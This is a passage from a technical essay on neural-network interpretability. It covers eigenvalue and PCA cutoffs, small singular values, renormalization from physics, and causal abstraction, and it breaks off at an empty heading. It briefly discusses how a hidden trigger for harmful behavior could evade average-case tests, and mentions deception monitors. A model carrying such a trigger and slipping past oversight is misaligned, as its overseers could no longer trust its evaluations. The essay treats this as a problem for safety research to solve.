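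Larger activations have the same effect as more properties. If each animal had one private property, but the network represented it about 3.2 times as strongly, the matrix would be the same. How often each item appears in the dataset can also change the order. With the original similarities, if each animal appears ten times and each plant once, the nonzero eigenvalues are about 50.9, 10, 4.1 and 1, and the canary-salmon contrast again ranks second. It ranks second whenever the animals appear more than four times as often as the plants.

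For PCA, a simple formula separates these influences. If a property occurs on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of other properties, and adds $s$ units along a direction of its own, the variance along that direction is

$$s^2\, p(1 - p)$$

A property present on half of all inputs with strength 1 has a variance of 0.25. A property present on 10% of inputs with strength 2 has a variance of 0.36, so it ranks higher. A property present on 95% of inputs with strength 1 has a variance of about 0.05. PCA can therefore rank a very general property near the bottom.

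Trained networks have similar imbalances. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several independent properties of each example through separate outputs. An easy property was the value of a single input, and a hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. A small network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. A plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters, divided entirely by the easy property.

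Lampinen and colleagues then varied how often the properties occurred. Properties present in 10% of the data accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network's outputs were again correct for all of them. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap in variance between the easy and hard properties but did not close it.

Their experiment with English-like sentences is the most relevant to generality. Near the output of a transformer, a noun's identity accounted for more variance than whether it was singular or plural, even though identity is the narrower property. This is probably because there were many possible nouns but only two grammatical numbers. The biases also varied with architecture. In some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than color, although the networks learned color faster, so features learned earlier do not always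 account for more variance.

### Equal eigenvalues

In the original example, the canary-salmon and oak-rose contrasts both have an eigenvalue of 1. As in PCA, the matrix then determines only the plane they span, so another valid pair is:

| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The first groups the canary with the oak, and the second groups it with the rose. Neither grouping is meaningful in these data. A cutoff after three eigenvectors is also ambiguous, because it could separate the animals, the plants or both, depending on which vector the software returns.

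Saxe and colleagues show that adding one property, bright color, settles the choice. Only the canary and the rose have it. The eigenvalues become 8.2, 3, 1.8 and 1. One eigenvector still separates the kingdoms, but the third eigenvector now groups the canary with the rose, and the fourth groups the canary with the oak. The salmon's groups change although its properties stay the same. Even a tiny weight on bright color would produce the same groupings, because nothing else in the data breaks the tie.

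Nearly equal eigenvalues cause a similar problem. Suppose noise adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of a two-by-two diagonal matrix. The eigenvectors turn by about 3 degrees if the original eigenvalues are 3 and 1, but by about 32 degrees if they are 1.1 and 1. The same ambiguity affects principal components fitted to different datasets and the 56-dimensional blocks in Lin's addition network.

A regular tree always produces tied eigenvalues. In a tree that branches in two at every level and ends in eight items, one eigenvector describes what all the items share and one describes the first split. Two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues describe the next level of splits, and four with equal eigenvalues describe the last. The tree's regularity guarantees the order of the levels, but it also leaves most of the individual directions undetermined. Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity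 by placing a cutoff only at a clear gap between eigenvalues and interpreting the whole subspace above it.

### More categories than eigenvectors

The four-species tree contains seven categories: living things, animals, plants and the four species. A four-by-four matrix has only four eigenvectors, so not every category can have its own. The eigenvectors represent contrasts between categories, and identifying a canary takes three of them. In general, a tree that always branches in two has $2n - 1$ categories for $n$ items, but its matrix has only $n$ eigenvectors.

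Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues must also be perpendicular. A vector marking animals, (1, 1, 0, 0), and one marking canaries, (1, 0, 0, 0), have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. They can't both be eigenvectors of the same kernel matrix unless their eigenvalues are equal, so a parent category and its child generally have to share eigenvectors with neighboring categories.

A sparse dictionary avoids both limits by using different overlapping directions for different inputs. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares sparse dictionaries with principal components on the unembedding matrices of several language models. In two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, sparse dictionaries explained more of the variation in the matrix than 1,024 principal components did at every training checkpoint shown. The methods used different numbers of directions, both in total and per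 token, so the comparison doesn't show which would explain more if those numbers were equal. But it suggests that a sparse code can capture structure that even a thousand perpendicular directions miss.

### Small directions can matter

An eigenvalue cutoff is safe only if the directions below it have little effect on what the researcher wants to explain. Greenspan and colleagues interpret gaps in kernel spectra and low-variance directions as partial evidence that networks treat many directions as irrelevant, but some low-variance directions are essential.

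The hard property studied by Lampinen and colleagues is a clear example. They computed the average difference between activations with and without each property, then added multiples of that difference to the activations or subtracted them. Moving along the hard property's direction could change the network's answer about that property for every test input without changing its answers about the easy one. It also took a much smaller change than the easy property did. An analysis restricted to the top components would have missed this direction, even though it controls one of the network's two outputs. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, warns that such features may be hard to detect unless researchers already know what to look for.

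In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found a related effect in the weights of language models. A singular value of a weight matrix measures how much the matrix stretches an input along one direction, and its square is an eigenvalue of $W^\top W$. They compared the singular values of three models, BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, with the range expected for random matrices. Several types of matrix had singular values both above and below this range.

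They then compared the matching directions with the principal components of the activations entering each matrix. In one BERT matrix, directions at both ends of the spectrum had a similarity above 0.5 with at least one component. For a random direction in that 768-dimensional space, the best match would usually be a little over 0.1. In Pythia, the matches at the small end developed late in training.

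To test whether these directions affect predictions, Staats and colleagues divided each Pythia matrix's singular values into ten equal groups, from largest to smallest. They set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured how much worse the model predicted text from books. Removing the largest tenth always made predictions much worse. In the matrices that carry information into and out of the layers' neurons, removing the smallest tenth worsened predictions more than removing groups from the middle, so the ranking by size did not match the ranking by importance.

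The effect of removing singular values also depended on whether it was done before or after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation across five random seeds, but removing the smallest tenth afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. They suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values are useful. They also suggest, but did not test, that deleting these values from an aligned model could damage its alignment.

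Small singular values are only sometimes important. In an ordinary image classifier with three 512-dimensional layers, removing the smallest 20% of singular values had almost no effect. In the weight-editing experiment by Merullo and colleagues, low-ranked components mattered little for logical reasoning but more for arithmetic and rare facts.

These experiments ranked weight directions, so they are only indirect evidence about the eigenvectors of a kernel or Fisher matrix. The same caution applies whenever the ranked quantity differs from the observable. A weight direction with a singular value of 0.1 contributes 10 units to a layer's output if the activation along it is 100, while one with a singular value of 2 contributes only 2 units if the activation is 1. To justify a cutoff, researchers have to test how the discarded directions affect the chosen observable, or find a theory that bounds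 their effect, as renormalization does in physics.

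## Can renormalization from physics supply a common scale?

Renormalization is a set of methods that physicists use to remove fine detail from a description and adjust the rest to compensate. Greenspan and colleagues want to develop similar methods for neural networks, under the name scale-aware interpretability. They have a fairly precise list, drawn from physics, of what a theory of scale should provide, but they do not yet have a common scale for SAE latents, kernel eigenvectors and other kinds of feature. The most developed calculation so far applies to an idealized model of a network.

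### How renormalization works

A renormalization step first removes the finest variables (coarse-graining), then changes the units so that the new description can be compared with the old one (rescaling). Physicists repeat the step and track how each quantity changes.

Suppose a long list contains independent random numbers from one distribution. Coarse-graining replaces each pair of neighbors with their sum, and rescaling divides every sum by $\sqrt{2}$ to keep the variance the same. One round of both multiplies the mean by about 1.41 and the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, by about 0.71. After ten rounds, the mean is 32 times as large and the skewness is 1/32 of its original value.

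Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated steps, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays about the same. In this example, the mean is relevant, the skewness is irrelevant and the variance is marginal. Lists with different distributions all approach the bell-shaped normal distribution, because the other properties that distinguish them shrink toward zero. This is an example of universality, in which many fine descriptions lead to the same coarse one. A normal distribution with a mean of zero is a fixed point, meaning that the steps do not change it.

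When the parts of a system interact, removing some of them changes how the others interact. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, give the example of a row of spins with a coupling $J$ that measures how strongly neighbors tend to match. Removing every second spin leaves a shorter row with a new coupling $J'$:

$$\tanh J' = \tanh^2 J$$

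The correlation between neighboring spins is $\tanh J$. Spins two places apart have correlation $\tanh^2 J$, and they become neighbors after the removal. If $J$ starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11 in three steps. The correlations among the remaining spins stay exactly the same, because the new coupling accounts for the removed spins.

### Early claims that deep learning is renormalization

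Mehta and Schwab argued that some neural networks already work this way. They studied restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), which learn a probability distribution over visible units with the help of a layer of hidden units. Kadanoff's variational method, a form of renormalization, similarly connects the original spins $v$ to a smaller set of coarse spins $h$ through an adjustable function $T$. If $E$ is the energy function of the RBM and $H$ is the energy function of the original spins, then setting

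$$T(v,h) = -E(v,h) + H(v)$$

gives the coarse spins and the hidden units the same distribution.

This correspondence is exact, but it holds whatever the hidden units represent, so it doesn't show that training an RBM makes its hidden units represent large-scale properties. The two methods also choose their parameters differently, since Kadanoff's method minimizes a difference in free energy, while RBM training minimizes the divergence between the data and the model.

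Mehta and Schwab's experiment gave more direct evidence. They trained a stack of RBMs, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on simulated snapshots of a two-dimensional magnet. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's method. A penalty on the weights encouraged each unit to have few connections, but nothing in the architecture indicated which spins were neighbors, so the network had to learn that from the data.

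*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) objects that renormalization is closer to supervised learning, because physicists decide in advance which large-scale properties to preserve, while a restricted Boltzmann machine has no such target. The accuracy of a renormalization method has no meaning until physicists have chosen those properties.

Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, trained an RBM on snapshots of a magnet at temperatures from 0 to 6, then ran data through it repeatedly. The temperature of the outputs approached 2.27, the critical temperature at which the magnet changes phase. But renormalization normally moves a magnet away from that temperature. *Short sighted deep learning* (2020) explains that the critical point is unstable, so a renormalization flow ends there only with careful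 tuning.

*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) points out that the RBM's flow also differs from renormalization in keeping the number of spins constant. The resulting snapshots still reproduced the correct long-range correlations, so an RBM can learn the large-scale structure of a magnet without performing renormalization. RBMs are also rare in current AI systems, so even a closer match would reveal little about language models.

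In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) argue that the comparison between network depth and renormalization lacks a rescaling step, and they propose that broadening the training data supplies it. In their model, each step adds a new, very general feature, removes the most detailed one and keeps the total information constant. For example, a representation of animals on Earth might lose the difference between whales and dolphins when it expands to cover animals from many planets.

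They prove that these steps lead to a unique fixed point, where the probability of a pattern of features depends only on its most detailed active feature. In experiments with two kinds of small network, the internal representations moved towards this distribution as depth and breadth increased. But the proof assumes the features are already ordered from general to detailed, so it does not help researchers find that order.

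### Coarse-graining by the network and by the tool

Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics. They distinguish two kinds of coarse-graining. The implicit kind happens inside the network, which discards some details of its data during training and use. A researcher does the explicit kind afterwards, using a tool such as an SAE, a clustering method or an eigenvalue cutoff.

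Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, are a clear example of implicit coarse-graining. Adding noise to an image destroys textures and edges before it destroys the overall composition, so the noise level acts as a scale. Using a model of hierarchical data, physicists predicted that the class of an image would suddenly become unrecoverable at a critical noise level, and experiments on real data confirmed this.

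Language models have no built-in scale of this kind. The topic and the speaker usually stay the same over long stretches of text, while grammatical roles change from word to word. A model may therefore learn both slowly changing and quickly changing features, but it is not explicitly trained to separate them.

An explicit method should relate its own coarse-graining to the network's. Greenspan and colleagues specify what such a method needs and what it should produce:

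| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Features, such as latents or eigenvectors | A smaller set of features |
| A scale, and a cutoff on it | A ranking of these features by their effect on the observables |
| Observables, with an allowed error | A bound on the effect of everything discarded |

For example, a researcher might choose the probability that a model refuses a dangerous request and allow an error of one percentage point. The method would have to find a manageable set of features and show that all the others together could not change the probability by more than one percentage point.

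Existing tools provide only part of this. An SAE has features and something like a cutoff, and researchers can measure its average reconstruction error, but they cannot use that error to bound how much the missing information could affect a particular behavior. The amount of variance PCA keeps has the same limitation.

### Separation of scales

Greenspan and colleagues call the bound in the last row separation of scales. Suppose a network's output is $3a + 0.1b$, where $a$ and $b$ are features with values between −1 and 1. Dropping $b$ changes the output by at most 0.1 on any input, so $b$ is safely irrelevant if an error of 0.1 is acceptable.

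Now suppose the output also jumps by 5 whenever $b$ exceeds 0.99, which happens on one input in a million. The average error from dropping $b$ hardly changes, but the largest error is now 5.1. A test of average performance would probably miss the difference. A hidden trigger for harmful behavior could work the same way, so safety researchers want a worst-case bound, which would let them rule out many hidden behaviors without inspecting every fine feature.

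In physics, these bounds usually depend on a kind of independence between levels. In the row of spins, each removed spin interacts only with the two remaining spins beside it, so once those are known, it gives no further information about the rest of the row. Greenspan and colleagues call the general version hierarchical conditional independence and compare it to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simplified causal model matches a detailed one.

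Language can easily break this condition. A character's name in the first sentence of a story is a fine detail that the topic and style do not determine, yet it may determine a word in the last sentence. A coarse description that omits names would be a poor basis for predicting that word, though it might be enough to predict whether the story is cheerful. Whether the levels separate may therefore depend on the observable.

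Greenspan and colleagues suggest that latents produced by feature splitting might be safe to discard once the coarse features are known. This needs testing because, with feature absorption, discarding the specific latent for "short" would also remove the information that the word starts with S.

### Renormalizing Gaussian process regression

The most developed case uses kernel eigenvalues as the scale. Kernel regression, described earlier, fits its training labels exactly. Gaussian process regression allows for noise in the labels by adding a number $\sigma^2$, the variance of the noise:

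$$f(x) = K(x, X)\,\big(K(X, X) + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} y$$

The predictions can differ more from the labels when $\sigma^2$ is larger. In certain limits, this formula describes the average prediction of infinitely wide networks.

Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, worked out what happens when weak eigenvectors of the kernel are removed. They call these eigenvectors modes, and their eigenvalues $\lambda$ describe the kernel averaged over the whole data distribution. With an average of $\eta$ training examples, the share of a mode that the model learns is approximately

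$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2/\eta}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 100 examples, $\sigma^2/\eta$ is 0.01. The model learns 99% of a mode with an eigenvalue of 1, half of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.01, and only 1% of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. The noise and the amount of data therefore set a natural cutoff. With 100 times as much data, the model would learn half of the weakest of these three modes.

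The unlearnable modes still have an effect. The model cannot determine their values from the data, so together they act like extra random variation in the labels. Jefferson and colleagues showed that removing them increases the noise by the sum of their eigenvalues, $c$:

$$\sigma_c^2 = \sigma^2 + c$$

If there are 5,000 modes with an eigenvalue of 0.0001, removing them all raises $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 1.5. The model then learns 40% of the mode with an eigenvalue of 0.01, instead of half. Deleting the weak modes without correcting the noise would wrongly give half. The procedure removes modes in small groups, weakest first, and stops at the first mode the model can learn.

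The simple rule assumes that the removed modes' values are normally distributed across the data. If they are not, the extra noise can vary between inputs. Jefferson and colleagues illustrated this with a kernel that has only two modes, $x$ and $x^2 - 1$, and a target function with no overlap with either. The standard theory predicts an average output of zero. The calculation that removes the second mode predicts a small nonzero response along the first, because the noise now varies between inputs. This response appeared in simulations with datasets of 100 points.

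They also used the method to estimate how error falls as data increases. Suppose the labels have no noise and the $k$th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, a common pattern in real data. All the effective noise then comes from the unlearned modes, and the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to the number of examples. The error falls as $\eta^{-\alpha}$, which agrees with an earlier, more elaborate calculation. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten times as much data reduces the error to about 32% of its previous value. Jefferson and colleagues call this argument heuristic because it uses the approximation at the edge of the range where it is valid.

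This cutoff is better justified than keeping an arbitrary number of eigenvectors. It also suggests a way to improve the kernel methods described earlier. Greenspan and colleagues propose cutting off the eNTK at different eigenvalues to get a series of coarser approximations to a trained network. Researchers could check whether increasing the noise parameter after each cut makes these approximations more accurate.

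However, the calculation is still far from explaining a language model. Its modes come from a fixed kernel, whereas practical networks change their kernels as they learn. A mode above the cutoff can be learned from the available data, but it may have no clear meaning and no influence on the behavior a researcher cares about. The result also concerns the average prediction over many possible training sets and gives no worst-case bound for a single trained network. Greenspan and colleagues cite *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) as a step towards a less idealized theory.

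### Which scale, and what counts as nearby?

In a magnet, each spin interacts mainly with nearby spins. A good coarse-graining preserves this property, called locality, but some methods don't, even in physics. Greenspan and colleagues note that simply removing spins from a two-dimensional grid creates interactions between distant spins. Leaving out these interactions makes the description simple again, but it no longer preserves the observables exactly.

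In a network, "nearby" could mean neighboring tokens, similar texts or inputs with similar gradients. Token distance is an imperfect measure of nearness in a transformer because attention layers can carry information directly between distant parts of a text. If the chosen definition doesn't match how the network's parts interact, the coarse description could be harder to understand than the original.

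Greenspan and colleagues review a method called real-space mutual information, which learns which information about a system to keep. It searches for a few variables in a small region that carry as much information as possible about everything beyond a buffer zone around that region. Short-range details drop out because they do not help to predict distant parts. The method has worked on several physical systems, including irregular ones represented as graphs, but it still needs a measure of distance to define the buffer.

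Possible scales for a network include eigenvalue, noise level, range in the text and depth in the network. Theories can even differ on which end of the scale is coarse. In the Gaussian process calculation, the coarse description contains what the network can learn, but in Bayesian renormalization, which coarse-grains by discarding data, the coarse end is a network that has learned nothing.

Greenspan and colleagues compare the splitting of an SAE's "scientist" latent to a change of resolution in physics, but they treat dictionary size as a setting that influences what the SAE finds, like a network's width or learning rate, rather than as the scale itself. Earlier experiments support this view by showing that larger SAEs merge features as well as split them. Renormalization is also a rule for deriving a coarser description from a finer one, and no such rule turns a large SAE into a smaller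 one trained separately. Matryoshka SAEs come closer, because dropping their later latents leaves a smaller dictionary that can work alone.

They also argue that Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs both find coarse features before fine ones, which suggests that this order exists in the network. The evidence for matching pursuit SAEs is weak because they can select a specific feature before its parent.

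The personal blog Fruit of Preterition proposes a way to choose a scale from the eNTK. It turns the kernel into a random walk that moves more often between similar inputs. Applied to the earlier kernel for a comma, a period, "cat" and "dog", the walk has these probabilities:

| From | comma | period | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 4/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| period | 3/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
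| "cat" | 1/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| "dog" | 1/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 |

The walk stays within punctuation or within nouns seven times out of nine. Its eigenvalues are 1, 5/9, 1/9 and 1/9, and the drop after the second indicates two groups. Merging each pair gives a two-state walk with eigenvalues 1 and 5/9, which keeps the slow movement between groups and loses only the fast movement within them.

This method gives a concrete way to connect a cutoff to groups of inputs, and the lack of a clear gap would suggest that no natural grouping exists. It is still an untested proposal. The random walk needs nonnegative similarities, but kernels can have negative entries. One suggested solution is to use absolute values, but this would treat two inputs as similar even if a parameter change affected them in opposite ways. According to the blog, the method also has no clear equivalent of fixed points or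 universality.

### When discarded detail matters

If removing fine features changes an observable too much, Greenspan and colleagues list four possible explanations:

- The method coarse-grains along the wrong scale.
- The cutoff is in the wrong place.
- The measure of relevance does not match the detail that the computation needs.
- One of the discarded features is dangerously irrelevant.

A dangerously irrelevant quantity shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behavior. A simple model of a magnet shows how this can happen. Suppose the magnetization $m$ settles at the value that minimizes the energy

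$$-m^2 + u\,m^4$$

The energy has minima at $m = \pm 1/\sqrt{2u}$. If $u$ falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the positive minimum moves from $m = 1$ to $m = 10$. If $u$ is exactly zero, the energy has no minimum and $m$ grows without limit, so predicting $m$ requires the $u$ term, however small it gets.

Some features in neural networks may behave similarly. One possible example is the low-variance direction that controlled an output in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, though they did not track it under repeated coarse-graining.

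All four failures change the observable, so they look the same at first. Researchers could tell them apart by varying one choice at a time. If keeping a few more features fixes the problem, the cutoff was probably too high. If a different ranking works with the same number of features, the original scale or measure of relevance was probably wrong. If restoring one very small feature is enough, that feature deserves separate study.

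The support for renormalization in neural networks varies widely:

| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proved | RBMs and Kadanoff's variational method share a mathematical form |
| Derived with approximations | Unlearnable modes add to the noise in Gaussian process regression |
| Measured | RBMs trained on a magnet learn local blocks |
| Proposed | Language models have natural scales that allow useful worst-case bounds |

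Greenspan and colleagues plan to start with artificial data whose hierarchy is known, so that researchers can check whether a method recovers the true levels. One candidate, the random hierarchy model, generates text from a tree. A top-level symbol expands into several lower-level symbols by randomly chosen rules, and the process repeats until it produces the visible tokens. Earlier research on this model found that the size of the training set limits the distance over which a network learns correlations between tokens. Similarly, in the Gaussian process result, the amount of data determines how much detail the model can learn.

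Even without a common scale, researchers could compare tools on trained language models through a shared observable, such as the probability that a model refuses a request. They could remove SAE latents until that probability changed by one percentage point, then do the same with kernel eigenvectors. The two cutoffs would be equally coarse for that behavior. If the remaining features also carried the same information, that would be evidence of a natural scale in the network. Otherwise, the tools would give two different coarse descriptions with the same error.

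## What must a hierarchy satisfy to be consistent across scales?

Coarse and fine features form a consistent hierarchy only if researchers can move between its levels without getting contradictory answers. Four requirements make this precise:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Composition | Coarsening in two steps gives the same result as coarsening in one |
| Determination | The finer features determine each coarse feature |
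| Intervention | Changing a coarse feature has the same effect as some change to the finer ones |
| Stability | A new random seed or dataset produces the same hierarchy |

Some uses of features don't need a hierarchy that is consistent across scales. A deception monitor, for example, needs a feature that detects deception, wherever that feature sits in a hierarchy. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus in December 2026 from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

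### Coarsening in two steps

If $C_{s \to t}$ is the rule that turns a description at scale $s$ into a coarser one at scale $t$, composition means that

$$C_{s \to u} = C_{t \to u} \circ C_{s \to t}$$

Averaging pixels is consistent across scales, because averaging twice over blocks two pixels wide gives the same image as averaging once over blocks four pixels wide. A majority vote among spins can be inconsistent. For example, nine spins could form the blocks up-up-down, up-up-down and down-down-down. The blocks' majorities are up, up and down, so a second vote among them results in up. But five of the nine spins are down, so a single vote among all nine results in down.

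Eigenvalue cutoffs are consistent across scales, because going from 25 eigenvectors to 10 and then to 5 leaves the same five as going directly from 25 to 5. The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are consistent for the same reason. Separately trained SAEs have no built-in rule for getting from one dictionary to another, so researchers usually link their latents by cosine similarity, and those links can be inconsistent.

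Suppose a latent in a small SAE points at 0°, one in a medium SAE at 40° and one in a large SAE at 80°, all in the same plane. The cosine similarity is 0.77 for each neighboring pair but 0.17 for the outer pair. At a threshold of 0.7, the medium SAE's latent matches both of the others, but they do not match each other, so matching through the medium SAE links two latents that a direct comparison would not.

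A higher threshold can prevent this, but it has to be very high for many steps. If two successive matches each have a cosine of 0.7, the cosine between the first and last latents could be as low as −0.02. Each match needs a cosine of at least 0.92 to guarantee 0.7 after two steps, and 0.995 to guarantee it after eight. Peng and colleagues avoided long chains by comparing each SAE directly with every larger one. Even then, a latent's matches in two larger SAEs could be perpendicular to each other.

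Approximation errors can also grow across steps. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, describe a model of a room with two air conditioners. The first simplification removes one machine's effect on the temperature, and the second removes the other's as well. With both machines at setting 100, the KL divergence between the models' predictions was 0.22 for one step and 0.39 for the other, but 1.52 between the original and final models. They also showed that the overall divergence can be arbitrarily large even when each step's divergence is tiny.

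They propose a different measure, under which the total error never exceeds the sum of the steps' errors. In the same example, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37. Researchers who check each level of a hierarchy only against the next need a measure with this property.

### Determining coarse features from fine ones

Determination means that two inputs with the same fine features always have the same coarse features. Suppose a large SAE has latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for exclamation marks. All three are inactive on both an exclamation mark and the word "dog", so they cannot determine whether the input is punctuation.

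Absorption doesn't necessarily violate this requirement. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short" but a latent for "short" does, the two together still determine the first letter. The hierarchy then has to define the coarse feature using both latents rather than the general one alone.

Meaningless features can easily satisfy determination. For example, "comma or dog" is a function of a comma latent and a dog latent. The intervention requirement is stricter because it also depends on how the network uses its features.

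### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Let $L$ be the detailed model, $H$ the coarse one and $i$ an intervention on $L$. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if

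$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. Researchers then get the same answer whether they intervene on the network and translate the result or translate the intervention and run the coarse model.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that receives two pairs of numbers and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal ones. For the first pair, one hidden unit computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. The two units have the same value only when the numbers are equal, so together they represent the coarse variable "first pair equal".

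To test this, researchers can use an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input with these two units set to the values they had on another input. The output should change as if only "first pair equal" had changed.

Features in trained networks usually overlap across neurons, so researchers often rotate the activation space and look for coarse variables in the new coordinates. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation so that interchange interventions have the effects a proposed algorithm predicts. Its score is the share of interventions that produce the predicted output.

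Exact transformations compose, so if every level of a hierarchy is an exact transformation of the one below, the top level is also an exact transformation of the bottom one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that researchers can also carry an abstraction of this kind over to a reparameterized model. By contrast, rescaling a network's weights can change its top Fisher eigenvectors even if its outputs stay the same.

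The intervention requirement can rule out categories that seem natural. Suppose the observable is whether the next word begins with a capital letter. Turning on "punctuation" through a period makes a capital more likely, but turning it on through a comma makes one less likely. "Punctuation" therefore has no single effect on this observable, though it might on another. Rischel and Weichwald raise a similar problem with total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of cholesterol that diets can affect differently. They require researchers to specify how each coarse intervention works at the finer level.

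### Can any algorithm fit any network?

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the change of coordinates can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
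- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activations in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can extract whatever the algorithm needs, even if the network never computes it.

Their experiments showed that training can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interventions on Pythia language models with random weights matched the algorithm 100% of the time, even though these models could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

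Linear maps may miss features that a network represents nonlinearly, but unrestricted maps make the test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

They also found that the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on this kind of generalization. They accept that even a contrived map gives researchers a way to control the network, and so count it as a minimal form of implementation. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training. For instance, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, the same method should work for pairs of arrows.

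This reply gives researchers a practical test, but it doesn't specify how far a map must generalize. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting maps to linear ones is not enough either. Suppose a language model has a direction $g$ that records the gender of a sentence's subject as −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another direction, $n$, makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. The model never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

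A researcher might nevertheless treat $(g + n)/\sqrt{2}$ as a single feature. If $n$ is −0.5 for both "man" and "woman", copying this feature's value from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence raises both $g$ and $n$ by 1. The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb's number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in real models by training linear maps on grammatical agreement and on two-digit addition.

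A false parent feature could pass an intervention test by combining a direction that detects the parent's inputs with an unrelated one that controls the output. The risk is greatest when researchers train the map from activations to features on the interventions themselves. SAE latents and eigenvectors are less prone to this overfitting if researchers fix them before the test, though they can still mix unrelated directions.

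### When a coarse level is self-contained

A coarse description is especially useful if researchers can predict its future without going back to the finer details. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare this to software, which follows its own rules regardless of most details of the hardware. They consider a system with a fine state $X_t$ at time $t$ and a coarse state $Z_t = f(X_t)$, and define three kinds of closure:

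| Closure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Informational | The fine history predicts the coarse future no better than the coarse history does |
| Causal | The coarse history reveals every difference in the fine history that matters to the coarse future |
| Computational | Coarsening the simplest fully predictive model of the fine level gives the corresponding model of the coarse level |

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. For coarse states of this form, both also imply computational closure, but a level can be computationally closed without being informationally or causally closed.

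In the earlier random walk between a comma, a period, "cat" and "dog", the chance of staying within the same category is 7/9 from every token. Once the category is known, knowing the exact token therefore doesn't help predict the next category, so the coarse level is closed. If the chance of staying were 7/9 from the comma but 5/9 from the period, the coarse level would not be closed. Separation of scales is a looser condition that allows a small, bounded effect from the finer level.

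Closed levels don't always form a single sequence from fine to coarse. If an object's color and shape change independently, descriptions of color alone and of shape alone are both closed, but neither is coarser than the other. Rosas and colleagues show that the closed levels form a lattice, an ordering in which branches can split and rejoin, so a consistent hierarchy of features doesn't have to be a tree.

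A closed level can also be trivial. Pure noise is closed because nothing in the past helps to predict it, and a quantity that never changes is closed too. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare levels by the computations each performs, which identifies both cases as trivial.

Their examples include magnets, random walks and models of memory. To apply the idea to a language model, researchers could treat its layers as time steps, predict the next layer's coarse features from the current layer's, and check whether adding the fine features improves the prediction. With absorption it probably would, because the "short" latent carries first-letter information that the general latent lacks.

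### Stable links

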